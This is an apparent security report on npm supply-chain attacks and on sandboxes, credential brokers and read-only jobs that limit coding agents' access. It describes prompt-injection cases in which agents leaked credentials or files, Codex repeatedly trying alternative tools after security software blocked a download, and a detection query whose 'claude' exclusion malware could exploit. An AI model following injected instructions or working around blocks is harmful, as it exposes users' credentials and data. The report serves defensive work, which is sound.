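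SLSA grades build systems by how well they protect this record. Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record. Level 3 also requires isolated builds, so that one build can't alter another's cache and code in the build can't reach the signing credentials. According to several reports, TanStack's packages met level 3, but npm's provenance reaches only level 2. The SLSA project argues that a true level 3 system would have blocked the cache poisoning. Level 3 would not have made a malicious commit safe, because isolating a build doesn't remove malicious code from its source.

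Attestations are more useful when someone compares them with what a normal release should look like.

| Release | What the attestation showed | What could have raised suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025, and Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | There was none | Earlier releases had one |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The right repository, workflow and branch | Only facts outside it, such as the failed run |
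| Red Hat, June 2026 | The right repository and filename, but a short-lived branch | The branch |

A missing attestation is therefore more useful as a warning than a valid one is as reassurance. GitHub says researchers already investigate packages that suddenly stop using trusted publishing. But attackers keep producing malware with valid attestations. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another such npm package in September.

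SLSA also suggests having an independent party build the same source code on separate machines. If the project's builds are reproducible, a poisoned cache would show up as a difference between the two packages. This check takes a lot of work, and it wouldn't have exposed the malicious file in elementary-data, which was in the commit.

### The October flaw in npm's trusted publishing

The Red Hat attacker had to take over an account, but a flaw that Bloom Security disclosed in October 2026 let an attacker publish someone else's package without stealing anything. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified the approved repository by its name. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. An attacker could then create a new repository under that name, add a workflow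 with the expected filename, and receive publishing credentials.

GitHub's tokens already contained permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository, which another user can't copy. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored those numbers until the first successful release from the repository. This exposed only packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it from that repository.

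Bloom counted more than 1,500 such packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. GitHub already retires the names of some heavily copied repositories, and Bloom counted only names that an attacker could claim. Bloom tested the attack successfully on a package of its own, but says it is unknown whether anyone else used the flaw.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. The fix arrived on 2 October. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. npm also began rejecting tokens from jobs that start when someone comments on an issue. Zorz points out that GitHub hasn't said whether configurations that had published before the change were also tied to a permanent identity. If The Hacker News is right about the earlier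 behaviour, npm was already checking the repository ID numbers for those configurations.

An attacker could abuse a recycled name in a cloud role's rule in the same way. GitHub has therefore also added the permanent numbers to the subject claim, as BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes. GitHub gave new repositories the longer claim by default and set 18 June 2026 as the date for requiring it.

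The npm Trusted Publishing flaw is unrelated to agents, but Bloom argues that they increase the harm a hijacked package can do. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). It blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, but doesn't say that the package contained malware.

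### ChainDrop: one credential, many releases

A leftover publishing token can undo the protection of trusted publishing, as apparently happened at Cline. GitHub planned to revoke the oldest type of npm token in November 2025 and limit how long others could last, according to its *Strengthening npm security* (2025). ChainDrop still found enough working credentials to spread.

According to GitGuardian, the worm searched each infected machine for npm credentials and listed every package it could publish with them. It then downloaded those packages, added itself, raised the version numbers so that projects with version ranges would accept the new releases, and published them. When another maintainer installed one of these releases, the worm could find another credential and start again.

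According to Microsoft, the packages ChainDrop hijacked had a combined total of about 2 billion downloads a month. That figure reflects their normal traffic, not the number of machines the worm infected. The packages included keyv, so ChainDrop was probably the malware that began spreading through keyv in August, although the reported package counts differ.

How far such a worm spreads depends on how many new credentials it gets from each one it steals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credential can publish 5 packages, that each malicious release runs on 200 machines before npm removes it, and that 1 machine in 500 holds another usable credential. Each stolen credential then leads to 5 × 200 ÷ 500 = 2 more, so the number of newly stolen credentials doubles every round. If each credential could publish only one package, it would lead to 0.4 more on average, and the worm would soon die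 out. A minimum release age would have the same effect if it kept four in five of those machines from installing the release.

Shorter token lifetimes help less, because the ChainDrop worm used credentials within seconds of finding them. Replacing npm tokens with trusted publishing removes the tokens it was searching for, but ChainDrop also stole GitHub credentials and used them to push files to branches. If npm accepts a release workflow from any branch, anyone with a GitHub token that can add such a workflow can also publish the package.

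## Ways to limit what an agent's credentials can do

A release job does much the same thing every time, so its maintainers can decide in advance which credentials it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and fixing one bug may require a new package, a test database or code from another repository. That makes it tempting to give the agent every credential it might need, as LiteLLM did with the owner's token. Several vendors now offer environments that keep credentials out of the agent's reach or limit them to a single task.

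### What the agent can read and reach

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on an assigned task on a temporary machine and proposes its changes in a pull request. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, developers describe a recurring job in plain language, and an agent such as Copilot, Codex or Claude Code carries it out in the project's pipeline. Codex runs both in OpenAI's cloud containers and on users' own machines. Claude Code's sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs on the user's computer. Terok, the open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built, runs any of several agents in containers on a machine the user controls.

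| Design | Secrets the agent's process can read | Network it can reach | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Those stored for agents, during setup and the task | GitHub, package registries and other listed sites | Firewall, limits on pushing, human approval of pipeline jobs |
| Agentic Workflows | None, unless the project adds some | Listed domains | Read-only access, separate write jobs |
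| Codex in the cloud | None after setup, except in ordinary environment variables | Everything during setup, nothing afterwards | Removal of secrets, internet off for the agent |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Most files on the computer, unless the user blocks them | Domains the user has approved | Nothing until the user turns it on |
| Terok | None of those kept in its vault | Sites the user allows | Container, firewall, vault and a separate copy of the Git repository |

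OpenAI's Codex documentation dates from April and May 2026, and Anthropic's sandbox documentation dates from May 2026, so some of these defaults may have changed.

Copilot's agent can't read the project's pipeline secrets. GitHub keeps a separate set for agents, so a publishing token can stay in the pipeline while the agent gets only what it needs, such as a key for a test service. According to GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation can now share an agent secret across all its repositories. This saves work, but an attacker can then get the secret by misleading the agent in any one of them.

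GitHub acknowledges gaps in Copilot's firewall. It applies to programs the agent starts from its shell, but not to MCP servers or to the setup steps, where projects usually install their dependencies. The agent's secrets are already available during setup, so a malicious package installed then could probably read them and send them anywhere. The firewall also works only inside GitHub Actions. Copilot sessions can now also run in a newer kind of cloud sandbox, which the firewall may not cover.

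Anthropic explains that a command in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the project folder but can read almost the whole computer. The user has to add a rule to stop commands from reading the home folder. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead.

### Removing secrets after setup

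Codex in the cloud gives secrets to the script that sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, OpenAI first starts a container with the project's code and decrypts the secrets. The setup script then runs with full internet access and can, for example, use a registry token to download a private library. When the script finishes, OpenAI removes the secrets, turns off internet access and lets the agent run commands.

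If secrets and internet access are removed after the setup script finishes, an agent that later follows malicious instructions in a README has no token to leak and no connection to send it over. But this does little against a malicious package that the setup script installs, because the secrets and the internet are both available during setup. The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, for example, would have run the next time the script started Python after installing it.

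A setup script can also leave a secret behind. OpenAI tells users to put environment variables in a shell start-up file if they want them to last into the agent's session, and a developer who does this with a secret gives the agent access to it. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, one user describes a script that puts a GitHub token into Git's global settings to fetch private dependencies. Git stores those settings in a file in the home folder, so the token would stay there unless the script deleted it.

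OpenAI also saves the prepared container for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks. On business accounts, everyone who can use the environment shares the saved copy. A token or infected package left in the container could therefore be present in a colleague's task.

### A credential broker

A broker lets an agent use a key without seeing it. Take a call to the model's provider, which every agent has to make:

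1. The harness sends its request to the broker, with a placeholder or nothing where the key should be.
2. The broker checks that the destination is one it serves.
3. It adds the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
4. It passes the reply back to the harness.

Terok's vault stores the keys outside the container, encrypted with the help of the computer's security chip if there is one, and inserts them into outgoing requests. Agentic Workflows use two brokers, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). One holds the key for the model, and the other starts the MCP servers and holds their keys.

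A broker needs access to the unencrypted request to add a key to it. Claude Code's standard network proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can restrict which sites a command contacts but can't add credentials to the command's requests. A company can replace it with its own proxy that decrypts traffic.

OpenAI recommends a broker to developers who run its agents in environments they host themselves. The environment must still contain one key, which connects it to OpenAI. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read this key, so it has limited the key to making that connection.

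Malware in the container can't copy a brokered key, but it can send requests through the broker like any other program there. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy for model traffic to tell the agent from other code in its container. A malicious package could use the proxy to make model calls at the account holder's expense, which is what the LLMjacking criminals wanted. But the misuse ends when the container stops.

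The harm malware can do through a broker depends on which requests the broker accepts. If LiteLLM's agents had used a broker that added the owner's token to any GitHub request, malware could still have used it to remove the release repository's protection. A useful broker would have accepted requests to read code or open a pull request and refused requests to change settings. With GitHub's gateway, a workflow can set this kind of rule by listing the tools an agent may use and blocking the rest.

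### A read-only job and a separate write job

GitHub's Agentic Workflows separate deciding on a change from making it. If an agent sorts new issues, as Cline's did, GitHub first cleans up the text of each issue, for instance by removing links to untrusted sites. The agent then reads the issue and the code with read-only permissions. It can't post a reply or add a label, so it writes its proposed changes to a file and exits.

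GitHub next runs fixed checks on that file. They confirm that the project allows this type of change, limit the number of changes (to three pull requests, for example) and remove anything that looks like a credential. A separate job then uses a model to check the proposed changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds none, another job posts the reply. That job has permission to write to issues but not to change code.

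Since June 2026, the agent has been able to use the pipeline job's temporary token instead of a stored personal token, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026).

A permitted change can still contain harmful content. The GitLost leak, which began with a public issue, required permission to read private code and permission to post publicly. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a safeguard that the attackers could bypass with the right wording. A filter designed to detect tokens won't catch confidential source code. The model that reviews the changes may be no harder to fool than the model that made them, and Vyskočil and colleagues raise the same objection to any design in which one agent supervises another.

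GitHub also had to compromise on isolation, because coding agents rely on compilers and other tools on the machine, and many break in a bare container. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to much of the runner's file system and hides selected folders. In this mode, the runner's home folder is writable. If a project adds a step that leaves a credential there before the agent starts, the agent might be able to read it. GitHub says custom steps need a separate security review.

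Terok applies the same idea to Git, with a person doing the checking. The agent can commit and merge freely in a local copy of the repository, and the user reviews the result before forwarding it to the real one. This takes less attention than approving every command, but Vyskočil and colleagues admit that malicious code in a finished change isn't easy to spot, particularly if the agent has tried to hide it.

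Reviewing an agent's change helps only if nobody runs the code before the review. Liu and colleagues found that their attacks could succeed even when an assistant had no direct access to a terminal, because it wrote the malicious call into a source file that a developer would later run. An automatic test job is just as likely to run that file. GitHub therefore holds back the pipeline jobs on Copilot's pull requests by default until someone with write access approves them.

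### An identity for one task

An agent can also have its own account or token, with access only to what the current task needs. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the user's login stays in the real computer's keychain. When a session starts, the virtual machine receives a token that has fewer rights and is valid for that session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's login.

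Copilot's cloud agent has a GitHub token that covers only the repository it is working in. Its changes can go to only one branch, normally a new one created for the task, and it can't run `git push` itself. The agent opens its pull request as a draft and can't approve or merge it. The person who requested the work can't approve it either, so if the project requires an approval, someone else has to give it.

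Copilot's commits list it as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author, and they link to a log of the session. An investigator could therefore tell the agent's actions from its user's, unlike at LiteLLM. GitHub marks these commits as "Verified", which confirms that they came from Copilot. As with elementary-data, the label doesn't show that the code is safe.

A separate identity can't show whose instructions the agent was following. Copilot's agent accepts tasks only from people with write access and doesn't receive comments from anyone else, which blocks the route used in the attack on Cline. However, a maintainer may assign it an issue that a stranger wrote. GitHub removes hidden text from such issues, but the visible text still reaches the model.

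The service that issues tokens for each task needs wider access than any one of those tokens. An attacker who broke into that service, as one broke into LiteLLM's agent platform, might be able to issue tokens for every repository it serves.

### Data leaving through an allowed site

Anthropic learned from an outside report that Claude Cowork could leak files even though its isolation worked as intended. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's working folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work.

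The attacker supplied a credential instead of stealing one, so hiding the user's credentials or limiting their permissions wouldn't have helped. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token. The check had to be on the user's side because the upload looked to Anthropic's servers like a normal request from a paying customer.

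Coding agents often need package registries, so Copilot's default allowlist includes them, as does the list of common dependencies that Codex users can choose. But npm accepts uploads at the same address as downloads, so malware carrying the attacker's npm token could, in principle, publish a victim's files as a package.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits Codex to types of request meant for reading. This should stop an ordinary upload, but data can still leave in the web address of a request if the attacker controls a server on an allowed domain. OpenAI's list of common dependencies includes azure.com, where Microsoft's cloud customers can get addresses for their own servers. An agent could reach those servers only if the list covers subdomains, as GitHub's custom list does.

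Claude Code's proxy also relies on the site name that a program gives when it connects. Anthropic warns that malicious code could name an allowed site and then reach a different one behind the same provider. A company can avoid much of this risk by letting agents reach only an internal copy of the registry that doesn't accept uploads from them.

### Updating a library with the least access

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update the charting library from version 4.2 to 4.3, run the tests and open a pull request. The table lists the minimum access each step needs and the extra access the agent would have on the developer's laptop or in a test job with ordinary settings.

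| Step | Least access | Extra access on a laptop | Extra access in a typical test job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project | Read one repository | Every repository the developer can open, and personal files | Usually none |
| Download version 4.3 | Read from one registry | Any website, and a login that may publish packages | Any website |
| Install it and run the tests | Write to the project and temporary folders, and use a disposable database if the tests need one | SSH keys, cloud keys, cluster logins and the internet | The internet, and any secrets the project gives the job |
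| Save the change | Push to one new branch | Push wherever the developer can | None, or the whole repository if the job's token can write |
| Open the pull request | Create one pull request | Everything the developer's GitHub login allows | Usually no permission to do this |
| Call the model throughout | Send requests to one provider through a broker | The harness's own key or login | No model involved |

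If the library is public, the agent's process doesn't need to hold any secrets. The agent can download the package without credentials, a broker can handle the calls to the model, and a separate job can push the branch and open the pull request. A private library would require a read-only registry token, which a broker could also hold.

If version 4.3 were malicious, its code would run during the third step. With the least access, it could change the project's files and waste computing time, though a reviewer might notice the changes. On the laptop, it could take everything in the developer's home folder. In the test job, it could take whatever secrets the project had supplied, and GitHub would delete the runner afterwards.

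By default, Copilot's cloud agent comes close to this minimum. It can reach the registries, push to one branch and open a draft pull request. It also checks new dependencies against GitHub's database of known malware, but that wouldn't catch a malicious release nobody had reported yet. It exceeds the minimum mainly because any agent secrets the project has stored remain readable while the new version runs.

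By default, Codex in the cloud can't complete the update, because the agent has no internet access to download version 4.3. The user has to either allow access to the package registry or put the update in the setup script. Allowing the registry is safer, because the setup script would run the new package where the secrets are available.

With Claude Code's sandbox, the user would approve the package registry's address and need to add a rule that stops the agent from reading the home folder. In Terok, the agent can do everything except forward the branch and open the pull request. The user has to do both because Terok's Git gateway doesn't yet handle pull requests.

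### Few measurements of attacks stopped

Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. The reduction matters because users had been approving about 93% of requests and paying less attention as requests increased. Published figures measure convenience more than security, and neither of these shows how many attacks the sandbox stops.

An internal security exercise at Anthropic shows what can happen without such limits. In February 2026, a researcher there emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the computer's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. In 25 attempts with the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

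The instruction came from the user, so Claude had little reason to treat it as an attack, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped it. The reasoning is sound, but the 24 in 25 result comes from running Claude without those limits, so it doesn't test the sandbox. By default, the sandbox would have let the command read the credentials file. It would then have blocked the connection to the outside address or asked the user to approve it, and a user who had already agreed to run the prompt might well have said yes.

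Anthropic has also measured defences in the model. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5–6% of cases. The classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user caught about 83% of those that went further than they should have. These defences let fewer attacks reach the credentials, but an attacker who can keep trying will sometimes succeed.

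Vyskočil and colleagues don't report testing Terok against attacks or measuring how well agents work inside it. Liu and colleagues' attacks would be an obvious test for all five designs, but nobody seems to have published such a test. There is just as little evidence on how well agents complete tasks under these designs. OpenAI says that agents often perform better with more of a project's tools and dependencies installed, but gives no figures.

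### Why people switch the protections off

People are more likely to bypass a protection that blocks ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability the agent needs. The quick alternative is to turn off all permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

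Some common tools, including Docker, don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests listing them as exceptions that run outside the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may also ask to run it again without the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and carries on without it, so a developer who misses the warning may believe the sandbox is working. Companies can change one setting to make Claude Code stop instead, and another to prevent commands from running outside the sandbox.

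Codex users have had trouble with the removal of secrets. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user explains that their program calls language models, so it needs working keys whenever the agent tests it. The simplest solution is to store the keys as ordinary variables, which the agent can read. A separate key with a low spending limit would at least reduce the loss if someone stole it.

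Anthropic gave up some isolation to make Cowork more reliable. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so a failure at start-up left the user with nothing that worked. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside but still runs code inside, a change it says made little difference to security. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to reach other programs on the computer. These servers now run like any other software the user installs, without the virtual machine's protection. Some companies also complained that their own security software couldn't see inside the virtual machine.

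Price is a smaller obstacle to using sandboxes. At GitHub's listed June prices, one of its cloud sandboxes with 4 GB of memory cost about 13 cents an hour. Its sandbox for running Copilot's command-line agent on a user's own computer costs nothing extra but is off by default.

By default, GitHub lets each repository's administrators turn off the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent. They can also let pipeline jobs run on the agent's changes before anyone has looked at them. An organisation's owners can lock the firewall on and stop repositories from adding to the list of sites it allows. The owners will then get a request whenever a project needs a new site, and slow answers give developers a reason to run the agent on their laptops instead.

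## What the cases share, and how agents differ from pipeline runners

Many protections now built for agents come from CI/CD pipelines. They include disposable machines, tokens limited to a single repository, and separate jobs for anything that writes. These protections should work well if an agent's exposure is much like a pipeline runner's. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 provide early evidence of how similar the two are.

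### Ten attacks compared

The last column gives the earliest control that the affected project or company could have applied.

| Attack | What ran the hostile code | Did an agent choose to run it? | Where the credential was | Why the attacker could reach it | Earliest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | npm, through an install script | No, but the script then prompted agents to search for files | Variables and settings files on developers' machines | The script ran as the developer | Passing pull request titles to the shell as data |
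| Cline, February 2026 | npm, through an install script on a runner | Probably, because an issue title told it to | The nightly release job | That job loaded a cache the agent's job could write to | Giving the issue-sorting agent no shell |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Runners that used the altered action or scanner | No | The runner's memory and disk, and the metadata service | The scan ran in the same job as other steps' secrets | Keeping outsiders' code out of a check that had secrets |
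| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Python, when it started or loaded the proxy | No | Files, variables and Kubernetes service account tokens | The code ran as the user or inside the container | Pinning the Trivy scanner |
| elementary-data, April 2026 | A runner's shell, from a pull request comment | No | The job's own GitHub token | The token could write code and start a release | Passing comments to the shell as data |
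| TanStack, May 2026 | The release job, from an altered cache | No | The release job, which could request OIDC tokens | Every step in the job could request them | Not building outsiders' code in a privileged check |
| Red Hat packages, June 2026 | A false release job | No | Publishing access that npm issued to the job | npm accepted the release file from any branch | Letting only the main branch publish |
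| Azure/durabletask, June 2026 | A harness or editor, on opening the project | Only where Cursor's agent followed a planted rule | Developers' machines | The user had trusted the folder | Fully replacing a contributor's credentials in May, if they were the way in |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | The editor, on loading the extension | No | Developers' machines | Extensions run as the user | Removing credentials from session records before sharing them |
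| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Pipeline jobs that the attacker added | No | An owner's GitHub token on the agent platform | A leaked master key still worked | Revoking the master key |

Five of these attacks needed no agent: Trivy, LiteLLM in March, elementary-data, TanStack and Red Hat. Some reports, including one by the security company SOCRadar, attribute the first Trivy theft to hackerbot-claw, but even if they are right, that agent belonged to an outsider and Trivy's maintainers had not given it access.

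Nx's malware would have stolen nearly as much without agents, and the durabletask commit included a VS Code task that didn't need an agent. In the two October attacks, no model made a bad decision, but agents were part of the reason the credentials were there to steal. LiteLLM kept the owner's token on a server so agents could open pull requests, and the Cursor attacker found credentials in records of agent sessions.

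Only the Cline attack depended on a model choosing to run the attacker's package. The altered Trivy extension also relied on agents following a prompt, but nobody has publicly confirmed a theft through it.

Ten well-known attacks are not a representative sample and may understate the role of agents. People noticed most of these attacks because of something conspicuous, such as a frozen laptop, an odd release or a public repository full of stolen files. An agent that follows a stranger's instruction to read one key and send it away may leave no such sign.

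### The case for treating an agent as another runner

The operating system treats an agent's shell like any other process. Like an agent, a pipeline runner is never fully predictable, because any of its dependencies may have become malicious since its last run. People who secure pipelines therefore have to assume that hostile code will run and limit what it can reach. Keeping a key off the machine protects it equally from malware in a package and from a misled agent.

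In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), identity specialists Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues propose applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. These standards include OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act with limited permissions without knowing the user's password, and an architecture for giving programs their own identities. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, has adopted the proposal, though it is still a draft.

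IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, states the position more bluntly: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap". The draft itself, however, says existing standards may need extending, and one of its aims is to find gaps in them.

The attacks support this view quite well. Except for removing shell access from Cline's agent, the controls in the last column are ordinary practice for pipelines and credentials. They also worked where people had used them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the official container image was unaffected in March because it pinned its dependencies.

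GitHub Apps, which could have replaced the owner's token in October, were also already available. Their tokens expire after an hour, and GitHub (2026) kept that limit when it changed the token format this year. Most of the advice Microsoft wrote for pipelines after the Trivy attack would suit agents unchanged, including granting the fewest permissions that work, fetching secrets only when a step needs them, and starting each job on a clean machine.

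### Where the comparison breaks down

People who want separate treatment for agents mostly accept these controls but doubt they are enough. Replying to the draft, NHI Mgmt Group argues that identity systems were designed for human sessions and unchanging services, while an agent acts, delegates work and reconsiders what it is doing as it runs. Liu and colleagues focus on how trusted instructions mix with untrusted text. Bagmar and Saraf write that agents inherit every existing package risk "and add a new one" because they follow installation instructions in documentation without questioning them.

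In their guidance on agents, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners list new risks, including unexpected behaviour and uncertainty about who is accountable, but recommend managing them within existing security frameworks.

An agent's needs are harder to list in advance than a pipeline's, because it chooses its commands and packages as it goes. It can also respond to a blocked command by trying another. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes Codex trying to download a Python installer from Python's official site with a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. Security software blocked the attempt, so Codex tried several variations over ten minutes and then switched to a second tool of the same kind. An ordinary pipeline job would have failed and waited for someone to fix it, unless its author had scripted alternatives.

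Untrusted text is a harder problem for agents than for runners, because an agent often has to interpret it to do its job, as Cline's agent did. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which well-defended coding agents never carried out an explicit malicious instruction. When the researchers hid the same payload in documentation that the agents reused, it got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts.

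Attackers are already writing agent skills that target this weakness. Liu and colleagues cite a study by the security company Snyk, which scanned 3,984 skills from public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

The argument that agents differ from pipelines because they use a person's identity is weaker. Agents don't need to do this, since GitHub's Copilot agent has its own identity. Ordinary pipelines can also hold personal credentials, as LiteLLM's did with two engineers' tokens.

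### Developers' machines before agents

Developers' machines were exposed long before agents, which is an obvious objection to treating agents separately. Bagmar and Saraf concede that the lack of checks on packages "predates AI agents". In one earlier attack, a fake copy of torchtriton, a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch, took SSH keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard install command. In another study they cite, Tschacher counted 45,334 installations of packages with deliberately misspelled names in two weeks.

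People still make such mistakes. More than 960 public requirements files list tdqm, a misspelling of the progress-bar library tqdm. Someone has registered the misspelled name on PyPI. The count includes copies of the same project, and agents may have written some of the files. Bagmar and Saraf cite other research, which found that developers judge a package by its reputation and don't review its code. So an agent that installs whatever the README names isn't obviously more careless than its user.

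The objection is right about what malware can reach, because the same keys were in the same folders before anyone installed an agent. But agents add two risks. They can act on instructions that only an agent would follow, and when they install packages all day, they have more chances to pick up a bad release. Busy pipelines also have the second risk, but most developers' laptops didn't have it before.

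Agents also change who sees a warning. Bagmar and Saraf argue that people have been partly protected because they may notice a strange name or address before pressing Enter. They didn't measure how often this happens, but they did test whether agents pass on the report of known vulnerabilities that npm prints after installing a package. Across 20 vulnerable packages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the report on to the user every time, while GPT-5.5 did so once. A developer at the terminal would at least have had the report on the screen. For agents, a check that blocks the install is therefore much safer than one that prints a message.

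### Do agents choose worse packages than people?

If agents chose packages badly even without an attacker, that would be another reason to treat them separately. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories, using the files where projects list their dependencies. For each added or updated package, they checked whether the chosen version had a publicly known vulnerability at the time of the pull request.

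| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Additions and updates that chose a known-vulnerable version | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a fixed version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that only a major upgrade would fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

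Agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people did. They also introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, whereas people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. A large share of the vulnerable versions agents chose needed a major upgrade, which suggests that agents often picked quite old versions, perhaps because they wrote version numbers from memory.

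But the two groups were evidently doing different work, since people changed almost 10 dependencies per pull request and agents fewer than 2. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the tasks were similar, and offer the human figures only as context. The comparison reverses when counted by pull request, with agents introducing about 3 vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests and people about 10. A few very large pull requests could also strongly affect either percentage. The study appeared in January 2026, so its agents are old by now.

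*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys written into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. No kind of vulnerability it examined was reliably more common in the agents' code.

Unlike a malicious version, a known-vulnerable one also doesn't steal anything when installed. So these figures are weak evidence that agents' own choices expose more credentials than people's do. A stronger reason to treat agents separately is how easily an outsider can influence those choices.

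### When normal work looks like theft

Agents also make thefts harder to recognise. Microsoft's article on the Trivy attack includes searches that security teams can run on their machines' activity logs. One looks for the command the malware used to copy every secret in a Kubernetes cluster. It excludes matches that a program called "claude" started, either directly or through one other program, and any command that contains the word "claude".

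Microsoft doesn't explain why it excludes Claude Code by name. The likely reason is that Claude Code runs such commands during legitimate work, for instance when a developer asks why an application can't log in to its database, and these matches would hide the real attacks.

Because of the exception, the search skips the command if a prompt injection causes Claude to run it directly. The search can still find code from a malicious package that an agent installs, because that code usually runs several processes below the agent. Excluding commands by a word in their text is riskier, because malware can include that word. Microsoft also lists automatic alerts for attempts to read a cluster's secrets, and these may not have the same exception.

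The security company Elastic made the opposite choice with *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, a detection rule that raises a high-severity alert when an AI tool opens files likely to hold credentials. On Linux, the rule can detect only the creation of such files, so it would miss an agent that reads an existing key. Alerts of this kind can also be too frequent to be useful. When Elastic investigated a developer's Mac running Claude Code, it found that noisy AI-related alerts had come before the signs of credential theft.

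Sophos measured which of its detection rules agents triggered during one week of June 2026. On Windows machines where it blocked something an agent had started, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the detections. Many came from a popular add-on that decrypts the browser's stored login data so that an agent can use websites. In another case, Claude Code was running with its approval prompts turned off when it closed the user's browsers, ran a script that opened the browsers' password stores, and listed the logins saved in Windows.

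Sophos considers the browser add-on almost certainly harmless, but says that the second case would justify a call from an analyst. The figures show that rules written to catch intruders now also catch coding agents. Sophos calls the data a first look and gives no total number of machines and no comparison with developers who don't use agents, so the figures don't show how often agents touch credentials.

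Recognising that a process is an agent solves only part of the problem. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a detector for agents that a company hasn't approved, and tests it on one Windows computer with 12 simulated agents and 9 harmless programs. Some of the harmless programs behaved exactly like agents but connected to a service that had nothing to do with AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all of these lookalikes, while the new detector flagged none because it also checked which service each program connected to. The detector found every agent in most runs, but only about a third of its scans detected an agent that ran intermittently.

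Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify the agent but not whose instructions it was following. A hijacked agent connects to the same model provider as before, from the same program and under the same user's name. The session log may contain the injected text, but someone would need a reason to read the log.

This difference from a pipeline runner depends partly on where the agent works. A runner that only builds a library has no reason to list a cluster's secrets, so a security team can treat any attempt as an attack. The same is true of an agent in a container that was never given a cluster login. On a laptop, the developer, the agent and any malware all act as the same user, and all three may have opened the same key file that day.
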